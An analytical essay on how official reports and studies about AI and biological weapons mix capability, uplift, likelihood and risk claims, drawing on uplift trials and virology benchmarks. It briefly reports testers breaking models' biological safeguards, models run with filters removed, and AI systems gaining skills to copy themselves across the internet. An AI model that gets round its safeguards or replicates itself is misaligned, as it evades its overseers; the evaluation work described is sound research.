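# From "could assist" to "how likely": capability judgments and probability judgments in reports on AI and biological weapons

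## Capability, likelihood, severity and risk

Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. Several kinds of organisation now publish reports on whether artificial intelligence (AI) could help someone make them. Most cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and some cover specialised tools that predict or design biological molecules. The writers test a model, or review tests that others have run, and judge whether it could help someone with weapons work, but they seldom estimate how likely an attack is.

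Governments and international panels write some of these reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and made no specific policy recommendations. State testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, run their own tests, and national academies convene scientists to review the field. AI developers also test their own models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, covers biological knowledge and experimental design, with the caveat that the tests leave out other abilities that could matter in real use. In the essay *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio says that developers differ in how much access they give outside testers and often set the scope of the testing themselves.

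Reports on AI and biological weapons often make capability judgments, which are statements about what a model can do or help a person do under stated conditions. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A reader who wants to know whether to expect an attack needs a likelihood judgment, a statement in numbers or words about how probable an attack or epidemic is in a given period, and this finding does not include one.

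"Could not exclude" is also compatible with any amount of help, from none to a great deal, and Bengio and colleagues add that it remains hard to assess how far material barriers still hold people back. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) starts from the same problem, that worrying test results would not by themselves show how much the overall risk of attack had risen. Yet Bengio and colleagues want institutions to act on AI risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", which requires more than a capability judgment.

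### Three questions that define a risk

The standard definition of risk comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, with nuclear reactors among their main examples, held that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible course of events, or scenario, gets one line in a table, with a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole table, which they write as a set of triplets:

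R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

In biosecurity, each line of the table is a threat model, a specified combination of actor, agent, route and harm. One line might describe a small untrained group that tries to use a known pathogen, and another a state laboratory. No such list is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick add a line for everything the analysts have not thought of, and they insist that this line needs a probability too.

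They use "probability" to mean a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, and "frequency" to mean the results of repeated trials. The distinction matters here because there is no long record of repeated trials for catastrophic biological attacks. The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon of risk terms (DHS, 2010) notes that historical frequencies generally cannot give precise estimates for events this rare, while a degree of belief can still draw on expert judgment and models.

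Kaplan and Garrick also separate a risk from a hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in a liner. In their notation, a hazard is the same table without the probabilities, so it lists only scenarios and damages. Many warnings about AI and biology have this form. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) relays an expert consensus that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, with potentially major consequences for public health. This statement pairs a capability with a severity (how much harm an event would do if it happened). It describes a hazard, perhaps a serious one, but contains no estimate of how likely the harm is.

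The word "risk" in a title or table does not reliably show what the writers assessed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) presents "risk tiers" for biological AI as a heuristic rather than a validated score. The tiers combine capability, accessibility and potential consequences. Accessibility affects likelihood but is not an estimate of it. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues contrast "evaluations", meaning direct tests of a model, with "risk assessments", but the assessments they propose use literature and expert advice largely to find out what the tools can do.

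Security agencies often fold Kaplan and Garrick's questions into a product. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, has the usual version:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

In the DHS lexicon, threat is the likelihood that an adversary attempts an attack, which depends on both intent and capability. Vulnerability is the likelihood that the attack succeeds if attempted, and consequence is the attack's effect, such as the number of deaths. Threat and vulnerability together determine how likely a successful attack is. An AI model that guides people through laboratory work could increase an adversary's capability and the chance of success, but a test of the model does not measure anyone's intent.

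The formula has known weaknesses. Whitfield, Buehring and Bassett report in *GRiP* that in 2010 some of the department's own security staff objected to a multiplication rule that could give a risk of zero. DHS also cautions that when an event involves human choice, its probability may depend on its consequences. An attacker may pick a method because of the damage it would do, so an analyst cannot always estimate the three factors separately and then multiply them.

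### Five kinds of claim

An invented example helps to show how much a test result can establish. Suppose researchers give a harmless laboratory task to people with no laboratory training. They randomly assign half to work with an AI model and the internet, and the other half to work with the internet alone. In the group with the model, 15% complete the task, compared with 5% in the other group. Researchers have run real trials of this general design, but these numbers come from none of them. A report on this trial could make five different claims.

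| Kind of claim | What a report might state |
|---|---|
| Test score | 15% of novices with the model completed the task, against 5% without it. |
| Capability judgment | The model can help novices complete laboratory tasks of this kind. |
| Uplift claim | The model raises novices' success rate by 10 percentage points over the internet alone. |
| Likelihood judgment | The model raises the probability of a biological attack next year from 0.1% to 0.3%. |
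| Risk conclusion | The added danger is too great to release the model without further safeguards. |

The test score requires only an accurate count, but the size of the trial still matters. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points. With 20 in each group, the result would be three people in one group against one in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

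The capability judgment generalizes from a result on one task to a kind of task. Writers who apply it to weapons work must also assume that the harmless task requires similar skills. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general failure of pre-release test results to reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Tests can also understate what models can do. The experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted saw a growing mismatch between what testers can demonstrate about models and what the most advanced systems can do in practice.

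Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. The invented trial supports an uplift claim directly because it has a comparison group, which many published tests lack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, uses automated question sets as a proxy and describes trials with human participants as the more direct measure. A model's score on such a question set can support a capability judgment, but it cannot show how much better a person would do with the model than without it.

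A likelihood judgment is a much larger step from the trial, which contains no information about how many people would attempt an attack, whether they resemble the participants, or what would stop them at other stages. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker with a competent plan would still need equipment, time and tacit knowledge (practical skill gained by doing the work). They nonetheless think assessments should aim to find out whether a model meaningfully raises the likelihood of large-scale harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists risk analysis and prediction as a research area separate from system evaluation.

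Novices in the trial succeeded three times as often with the model. Attacks would also become roughly three times as likely if every would-be attacker resembled those novices, every attack depended on a task like this one, and nothing else changed. But the trial is also consistent with other outcomes. If half of the original 0.1% came from trained people whom the model does not help, the novices' half would triple from 0.05% to 0.15%, and the total would be 0.2%, twice the old figure. If all of the original 0.1% came from such trained people, the total would not change. If the model also encouraged more people to try, the total could exceed 0.3%.

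A risk conclusion combines likelihood with severity and is used to decide what to do, so it also needs a standard for deciding. Kaplan and Garrick argue that a risk is acceptable only as part of an option that also has costs and benefits. Two officials who agree on the 0.3% and the likely death toll can still disagree about releasing the model if they value its benefits to medicine differently.

### Reading the numbers

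**Relative and absolute increase.** A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is a tripling, or a rise of 0.2 percentage points. The success rate in the invented trial also triples, from 5% to 15%, but the absolute increase is 10 points, fifty times as large. Reporting only that a rate tripled hides this difference, but a reader told only of a 0.2-point rise would not see how much the situation has changed. It is safest to give both figures and the starting value.

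Risk terms can mislead because their definitions vary. The National Academies explain in a lexicon of risk terms that "relative risk" in biomedical usage can mean the rate of harm in an exposed population divided by the rate in an unexposed one. DHS defines it more broadly as the ratio of any two risks, and gives "absolute risk" a second sense, the risk that would exist with no protective measures. The National Academies committee advises agencies to adopt its definitions or explain at the outset why they use others.

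**Baseline and added risk.** Baseline risk here means the probability of an event before the AI capability in question is added. If the baseline is 0.1% and the total is 0.3%, the model adds 0.2 percentage points, which is the part that withholding it could remove. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk a new tool creates compared with existing technologies. The size of that risk depends heavily on which technologies count as existing. If a developer compares each new model only with the one before, five models that each add two points will raise novices' success rate from 5% to 15%, but no single comparison will show an increase of more than two points. Baselines are also hard to measure, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge complicate the attempt.

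**Annual and cumulative probability.** The probability of an attack means little without a stated period. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. This is slightly below 10% because some decades would have attacks in more than one year. On the same assumptions, 0.1% a year becomes about 1% over a decade, and 0.3% becomes about 3%. A constant rate is doubtful for a technology that changes from month to month. If the chance differs from year to year, an analyst can multiply together the chances of getting through each year without an attack and subtract the result from 1.

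**Conditional and unconditional probability.** A conditional probability assumes that something else has happened. In an example from the DHS lexicon, guards at a facility fail to stop an attack 10% of the time and security equipment fails 30% of the time, so an attempted attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. If the chance of an attempt is 5%, the unconditional probability of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.15%. A reader who mistook the 3% for the unconditional probability would overstate the chance of a successful attack twentyfold.

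Forecasts about AI are often conditional. Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 2% if some model passes a given test and at 1% if none does. If the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model passes, their overall estimate should be 1.5%. The 2% becomes their overall estimate only once a model has passed.

**Expected deaths** are the average of the possible death tolls, each weighted by its probability, usually per year. An attack with a probability of 0.1% a year and a toll of 10,000 gives 10 expected deaths a year. If AI raises the probability to 0.3% and leaves the toll unchanged, the figure rises to 30, so AI adds 20 expected deaths a year. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, describes this product of probability and damage as an often-used definition of risk.

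Kaplan and Garrick reject expected deaths as a definition of risk. A 10% chance of 100 deaths and a 0.1% chance of 10,000 both give 10 expected deaths, but they would call these different risks. The expected toll can also depend almost entirely on the scenario whose probability is least certain. Suppose that each year there is a 0.09% chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people and a 0.01% chance of one that kills a million. The expected toll is about 101 deaths a year, 100 of them from the rarer event. An analyst who put the rarer event's probability at 0.001% would cut the total to about 11. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Where the probabilities are uncertain, they ask for a family of such curves.

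## What official reports judge and what they leave open

The *International AI Safety Report* has come out in two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter Key Updates in between. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired all four. Readers can compare their wording on biological weapons over those thirteen months to see whether the claims changed or only the evidence.

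The executive summary of the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has three sentences on biological and chemical weapons. The first is a capability judgment that general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, "can provide information about biological and chemical weapons development", including expert-level laboratory instructions. The other two cover developers' extra safeguards and the uncertain effect of material barriers.

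According to the full section on these weapons, models now match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. The section calls the evidence that such knowledge helps people in practice "mixed". One trial found that models gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for part of the weapons process, compared with internet access alone. Those models had no relevant safeguards, so the result does not show how much the public versions would have helped. Earlier trials had found no effect or small ones, mostly too small to distinguish from chance, but they used older models, few participants and possibly the wrong kind of participant. Another trial, partly funded by an industry consortium called the Frontier Model Forum, had not yet reported results.

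Bengio and colleagues write that the main gaps in the evidence concern "translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates". Most tests also cover one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several. The report's evidence stops before December 2025, so it does not cover models released since.

The reports treat specialised biological tools similarly. One study they cite rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, or about 14% of the whole group. The rating combined dangerous capabilities with ease of access. "Potential" here means that someone could misuse the tool, and the 23% is a share of tools, not the probability of misuse.

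### What changed between the editions

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the year between the two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* as one of "fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research. This is a reasonable description of the capability judgments. The 2025 edition credited recent systems with "some ability" to give instructions and troubleshooting guidance for known weapons. Much of its evidence came from one model, OpenAI's o1, whose plans evaluators rated above those of PhD-level experts 72% of the time. OpenAI had not assessed whether the model was useful to novices, and nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work under a model's instruction. The edition a year later had more models and tests to draw on, including at least one trial with a substantial effect.

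The judgment about barriers also changed, though the reason is less clear. The 2025 report stated flatly that real attempts "still require substantial additional resources and expertise". The 2026 report called it "difficult to assess" how far material barriers constrain anyone, and attributed to "some experts" the view that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles. Bengio and colleagues report no measurement showing that equipment or materials had become easier to get, so the change may reflect greater caution about what they knew more than any change in the barriers.

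The wording about novices became weaker while the test scores rose. The 2025 report said its evidence suggested that AI "amplifies weapons risks by helping novices". By October, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) judged only that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", and called the evidence limited and contested. In November, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that three leading developers "could not rule out" such misuse. The 2026 edition uses similar wording.

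The change in verbs during 2025 is better explained by the sentences being about different things than by a fall in the danger. The January sentence covers any help with creating or accessing a weapon, and much of the evidence behind it concerned written plans. The October sentence is about developing a weapon, which takes far more than a plan. The November sentence is about what developers had managed to rule out. None of the three gives a probability of attack.

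Small changes in wording can broaden a claim even when the evidence is the same. The First Key Update reports that models did better than 94% of "tested subject experts" at virology troubleshooting, while the 2026 edition says 94% of "domain experts". Without the word "tested", the claim could refer to the whole profession rather than only the people who took the test.

### Other official reports

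The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests, so it needs to rely less on developers' accounts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing, and the institute warns early on that the report "should not be read as a forecast". In the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, published on 18 December 2025, the UK government likewise promises a picture of what systems "can and cannot currently do". In a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government praises the institute for "putting hard numbers behind a discussion often driven by speculation". The numbers for biology are test scores and measures of how much models helped people.

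One of these findings measures uplift directly. The institute asked people without scientific expertise to write laboratory protocols for a virology task. Those with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that people were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would imply about 34% with the model, more than triple the rate. If 50% had succeeded, it would imply about 82%, an increase of about two thirds. The outcome measured was a written protocol, which someone would still have to carry out.

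The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) deals with specialised biological tools. The National Academies directed the committee to consider transmissible threats with possible epidemic or pandemic-scale consequences, so the question already assumed high severity. The committee found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks. It also made a capability judgment that, unlike most in this field, identifies a limit. A figure in the report, as quoted in a commentary, describes current biological models as "limited in the capability to accurately model and predict pathogenesis", the process by which a microbe causes disease.

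*Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a more recent Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, refers to events of September 2026. It attributes its central claim, that people could misuse AI in the biological sciences, to some researchers, biotechnology companies, security experts and AI companies. It adds that someone would have to make and test an AI-generated design physically to learn whether it had any practical use. Another version of the briefing, without the September 2026 material, introduces AI's ability to design worrying DNA sequences with "Of particular note, some argue", where the version with that material has "These could include". The latter wording is less emphatic, but the kind of claim is the same.

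The table sorts the main statements by the kinds of claim set out earlier. The actor and baseline columns refer to the quoted sentence and the one or two sentences around it.

| Report | Date | Words used | Kind of claim | Actor named? | Baseline given? | Probability of attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | January 2025 | "sometimes performed better than human experts with access to the internet" | Test score | No | Yes, experts with the internet | No |
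| *International AI Safety Report* | January 2025 | "amplifies weapons risks by helping novices" | Direction of risk, without a size, based on a capability judgment | Novices | No | No |
| *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* | March 2025 | "limited in the capability to accurately model and predict pathogenesis" | Capability judgment | No | No | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, First Key Update | October 2025 | "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" | Capability judgment about the near future | "Users" | No | No |
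| Bengio and colleagues, Second Key Update | November 2025 | "could not rule out the possibility that these models could be misused" | Capability judgment left open | No | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | December 2025 | "significantly higher odds of writing a feasible protocol" | Uplift claim | Non-experts | Yes, the internet alone | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | February 2026 | "can provide information about biological and chemical weapons development" | Capability judgment | No | No | No |
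| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | February 2026 | "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone" | Uplift claim | No | Yes, the internet alone | No |
| Congressional Research Service | September 2026 or later | "AI can be repurposed or misused in the biological sciences" | Capability judgment, attributed to others | No | No | No |

Where the reports name an actor, they do so by level of skill, such as "novice" or "non-expert". These terms don't indicate how many such people want a biological weapon. Even the level of skill is uncertain. The 2025 report usually uses "novice" for someone with at most a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject, but notes that some testers mean any member of the public and others leave the term undefined. An "expert" may have a new PhD or decades of experience. Two studies that both find that AI helps novices may therefore have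 tested different kinds of people.

### What the verbs commit a writer to

"Could assist" is the weakest of the common phrases, and it is ambiguous. It can mean that a model has an ability, as in "this car could reach 200 kilometres an hour", or that something may happen, as in "it could rain". When Bengio and colleagues write that systems could soon assist users, they seem to mean mainly the first, since they are summarising tests of ability. A reader who takes the phrase in the second sense will read it as a forecast that the tests do not support.

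The 2026 executive summary combines several of these weak verbs in its statement that developers "could not exclude the possibility that these models could assist novices". Elsewhere in the same edition, the worry is that models could "meaningfully" help novices. The adverb matters because almost any competent reference source could give a novice some assistance. It is reasonable to ask a developer to exclude meaningful help, but excluding all help would be nearly impossible.

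"Lowers barriers" is a stronger phrase because it implies that something is easier than it was, or easier than it would be with other tools. But a writer can use it without saying how many people the barrier was stopping, or whether they would then face another one.

The claim that AI "increases the risk" or "amplifies" it goes further still. If severity stays the same, it means that an attack in a given year is more likely with the AI capability than without it. It doesn't specify either probability. The claim would be true if the probability rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, or from 0.1% to 10%.

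"An attack is likely" is about p₁ alone. It could be true even if p₁ and p₀ were equal, meaning AI made no difference. It is therefore independent of the claim that AI increases the risk of an attack, and a writer can consistently hold that AI increases the risk and that an attack remains very unlikely. Saying that AI "could assist" an attack establishes neither claim.

In their section on biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues use "likely" and "probably" only about technical methods and countermeasures, as when they write that better biosecurity can "probably" reduce biological risks at least in part. In the executive summary, however, they write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". They therefore seem to have left "likely" out of their statements about attacks because they judged that the evidence does not support it, and readers should not read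 it into those statements.

These documents also tend to report concerns without identifying who holds them. The National Academies' summary says that "some concerns have been raised" about biological tools, and the news release for the same study, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), uses almost the same phrase. The phrase doesn't indicate how many people are concerned, or whether they think misuse is probable or merely conceivable.

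### Where one kind of claim becomes another

Most of the writers are careful when they discuss uncertainty. The mistakes are in summaries and linking phrases, where a sentence shifts from one kind of claim to another.

The clearest case is in the 2026 edition, where Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm" by combining and tailoring information. The first half of the quotation is a capability judgment with an implied comparison. The second half is about how many people could cause harm, and it follows only if lack of expertise is what stops some of them. Suppose that 100 people want to make a weapon and all of them lack the necessary materials. A model that supplied all the missing expertise would not increase the number able to succeed. If 20 of the 100 lacked only expertise, the same model could add up to 20.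 In the report's next paragraph, some experts dispute this unstated premise, arguing that equipment, materials and complex procedures still stand in a novice's way.

The next paragraph opens with uncertainty about "how much AI systems increase the overall level" of biological and chemical risks. This wording assumes an increase and leaves only its size in doubt. The summary box at the head of the section describes uncertainty about "how these capabilities affect risk in practice", which allows for no effect, or even a reduction if AI helps defenders more than attackers. The second wording fits the evidence better. An increase may well be more plausible, but the report should give reasons for it.

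The same section also describes uplift in three ways that do not quite agree. In the heading on trials, Bengio and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They then report that some experts think AI makes weapons development "somewhat easier" than the internet alone does. In the passage on updates since the last edition, they write that "controlled studies and new benchmarks" suggest AI can give "substantially more" help than the internet. The controlled trial supports this last description for the tasks it covered, but the benchmarks do not, because they are standard tests of a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues say that larger studies must confirm the result.

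The 2025 edition claims that AI "amplifies weapons risks by helping novices", but nearby it acknowledges that the evidence from o1 concerned help for experts and that a novice with a good plan might still be unable to carry it out. The claim has some support from tests in which models helped novices to plan faster than they could with the internet alone. However, the edition also cites tests of a range of models that produced no significant improvement over internet-only plans. This evidence supports saying that AI "may help novices to plan", but the claim that it "amplifies weapons risks" also needed evidence about what happens after the planning.

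The same edition reports that one company had raised its assessment of its best model's "biological risk" from "low" to "medium". The change followed tests of how well the model could assist experts with operational planning, so the company had moved the model up a scale of capability. Because the scale has the word "risk" in its name, the change sounds to an ordinary reader as if an attack had become more probable.

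The First Key Update is inconsistent about AI and biological threats. It states in a summary box that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats", but a page or two later it says that AI systems "could soon assist" people with biological weapons. The first claim presents the threat as a current fact, while the second is a cautious judgment about the near future. Busy officials read summary boxes, and anyone who read only this one would come away with the bolder claim.

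The UK AI Security Institute first says that, "without robust safeguards", these capabilities are available to everyone, including people with harmful intentions. It then concludes, without mentioning safeguards, that some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists "are eroding". The institute has evidence that could justify dropping the condition, because its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the same tests show that safeguards can slow people down. Experts needed ten minutes to break the biological protections of one system and more than seven hours to break those of another released six months later, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It also cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since the answer may be wrong or of no use to a novice. How fast the barriers are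 eroding therefore depends on which system a person uses.

Fuller's news release makes the largest move from capability to risk, and in the least space. Its full headline states that "Monitoring and Mitigation Will Be Needed to Protect Against Misuse", which is a conclusion about risk because it concerns what to do. The body supports this with concerns that tools "could also be misused", but the study reports very little data on the risk. The conclusion may still be right, since monitoring costs little compared with an epidemic and a small chance of a very large harm can justify it. But that argument needs a judgment about cost and at least a rough idea of likelihood, and the headline gives neither.

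### Where likelihood does appear

Bengio and colleagues discuss likelihood directly when they cover AI systems escaping human control, but their section on biological weapons has no equivalent passage. They report that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly, with some experts finding such scenarios implausible and others thinking them likely enough to deserve attention. They describe the risk as one of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. They give no number, but readers learn that likelihood is a separate question and that experts disagree about it. A similar passage on biological weapons would have been easy to write.

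The 2026 edition also includes forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. They were developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters. The forecasts do not give the probability of an attack.

The UK AI Security Institute finds that models are getting better at the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet, but judges that they are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". It based this likelihood judgment about the whole task on test results for separate stages. It makes no comparable judgment about biological weapons. Such a judgment would be harder to make, because a biological attack also depends on people and materials that the institute's tests do not cover.

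The most exact probability in any of these documents is about cybersecurity. In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues cite the UK National Cyber Security Centre, which predicts that by 2027 AI will "almost certainly" make cyber offence more effective and efficient. The centre assigns that phrase a probability of 95–100%. This is a confident claim about uplift, meaning that AI will help attackers. It doesn't give the probability that a particular attack will happen or that attacks will do more damage overall. A similar figure for biology would tell readers how sure the forecasters were that AI helps, but not how likely an epidemic is.

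The closest statement to a likelihood judgment on biological attacks themselves is in the 2025 edition, and it concerns timing. The 2025 edition reports that some experts think "such risks are decades away", while others think that AI could cause harm on the scale of whole societies within a few years. The statement covers biological attacks, large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control together, so it is impossible to tell which of these the experts had in mind when they gave their timescales.

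## How a test result becomes a capability judgment

Capability judgments about AI and biological weapons rest mainly on three kinds of evidence. Researchers ask a model questions, score plans that people write with a model's help, or run trials in which some people attempt practical tasks with a model and others without one. Question tests are the cheapest and laboratory trials the most expensive, so question tests supply the most evidence, even though they are the furthest from practical work.

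### Question tests

The best-known question-based test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which presents problems from virology experiments that have gone wrong. Developers use it widely, and forecasters have estimated epidemic risk conditional on VCT results. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the test has 322 questions, and three dozen leading experts, who each answered a portion of them, averaged 22%.

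That average looks low partly because of the format. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick out all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models or colleagues. If errors were independent, someone who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a six-statement question entirely right only about 26% of the time. On the same assumption, a score of 22% on six-statement questions corresponds to judging about 78% of statements correctly, and a score of 58% to about 91%. The models did better than the experts, but the experts know far more virology than a reader might infer from a score of 22%.

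A 2025 comparison found that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts, or all but two of about three dozen, when each expert answered questions in their own specialty. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55% to 61% on the test. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's description of the model's tests and safeguards, reported 58%. It also reported that when Anthropic updated its version of the test, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

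Scores from different documents are also hard to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 279 questions in the full VCT but uses only the 107 that need no images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives an average human score of 40% on a related set of 350 SecureBio questions, almost twice the usual figure for experts on the VCT. In OpenAI's other tests, whether models beat experts depends on the task. Every model it tested did better than an expert at the 80th percentile on questions about tacit knowledge, but all of them did worse than the median expert when they had to find errors in laboratory protocols and explain the fix in their own words.

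A high score shows that a model has specialist knowledge. *ABC-Bench* (2026) notes that it does not show whether the model can apply that knowledge to work involving many steps and tools. Its tests combine biology with software, and leading models match or exceed experts on these too. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA successfully.

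Models do less well when they must decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records available at the time of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another test because everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from published figures may miss.

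### Scored plans

In a plan-scoring exercise, people playing attackers write a plan, and experts judge how well it might work. The best-known example comes from RAND, an American research institute, where Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) recruited 15 groups of three people for *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They randomly assigned some groups to use the internet alone and others the internet and a language model.

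The groups with a model did not write significantly better plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, gives the p-value as 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. This does not mean there is a 64% probability that the models made no difference. With only 15 groups, the exercise could easily have missed a real effect. Even with 15 groups split as evenly as possible, the average scores would have to differ by about one and a half standard deviations (a measure of how widely the groups' scores vary) for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

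Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the RAND study's limitations were too extensive for its findings to be conclusive. RAND's summary is less guarded, and states that existing models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". The exercise measured only the quality of plans, so this reassuring conclusion relies on the same unsupported inference from capability to risk as some official warnings.

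The models RAND tested are now several generations old, and a later trial had a different result. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. The institute listed no human uplift trials at the six other developers it reviewed, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

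Graders award points for each part of a plan, but one serious mistake can make the whole plan fail, so a score 2.5 times as high does not mean the plan is 2.5 times as likely to work.

### Uplift trials

Uplift trials come closest to practical work, though some take place entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems in eight sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. On the VCT, novices with models scored about 28%. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

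*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund it, so it is probably the trial whose results were still pending in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

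Participants worked in the laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together represent producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and allowed unlimited attempts. The models ran without the filters that usually block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

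The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). One more success in the group with models would have made the counts equal. The ratio of the first success rate to the second has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Readers given only the counts and percentages could easily conclude that models provide no uplift, or even that they hinder novices.

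So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting moderate help from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

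Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. A factor of 1.4 would raise a success rate of 5% to 7%, or one of 50% to 70%. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each step of a longer project would be wrong, because the same analysis gives a factor of only 1.32 for the whole core sequence.

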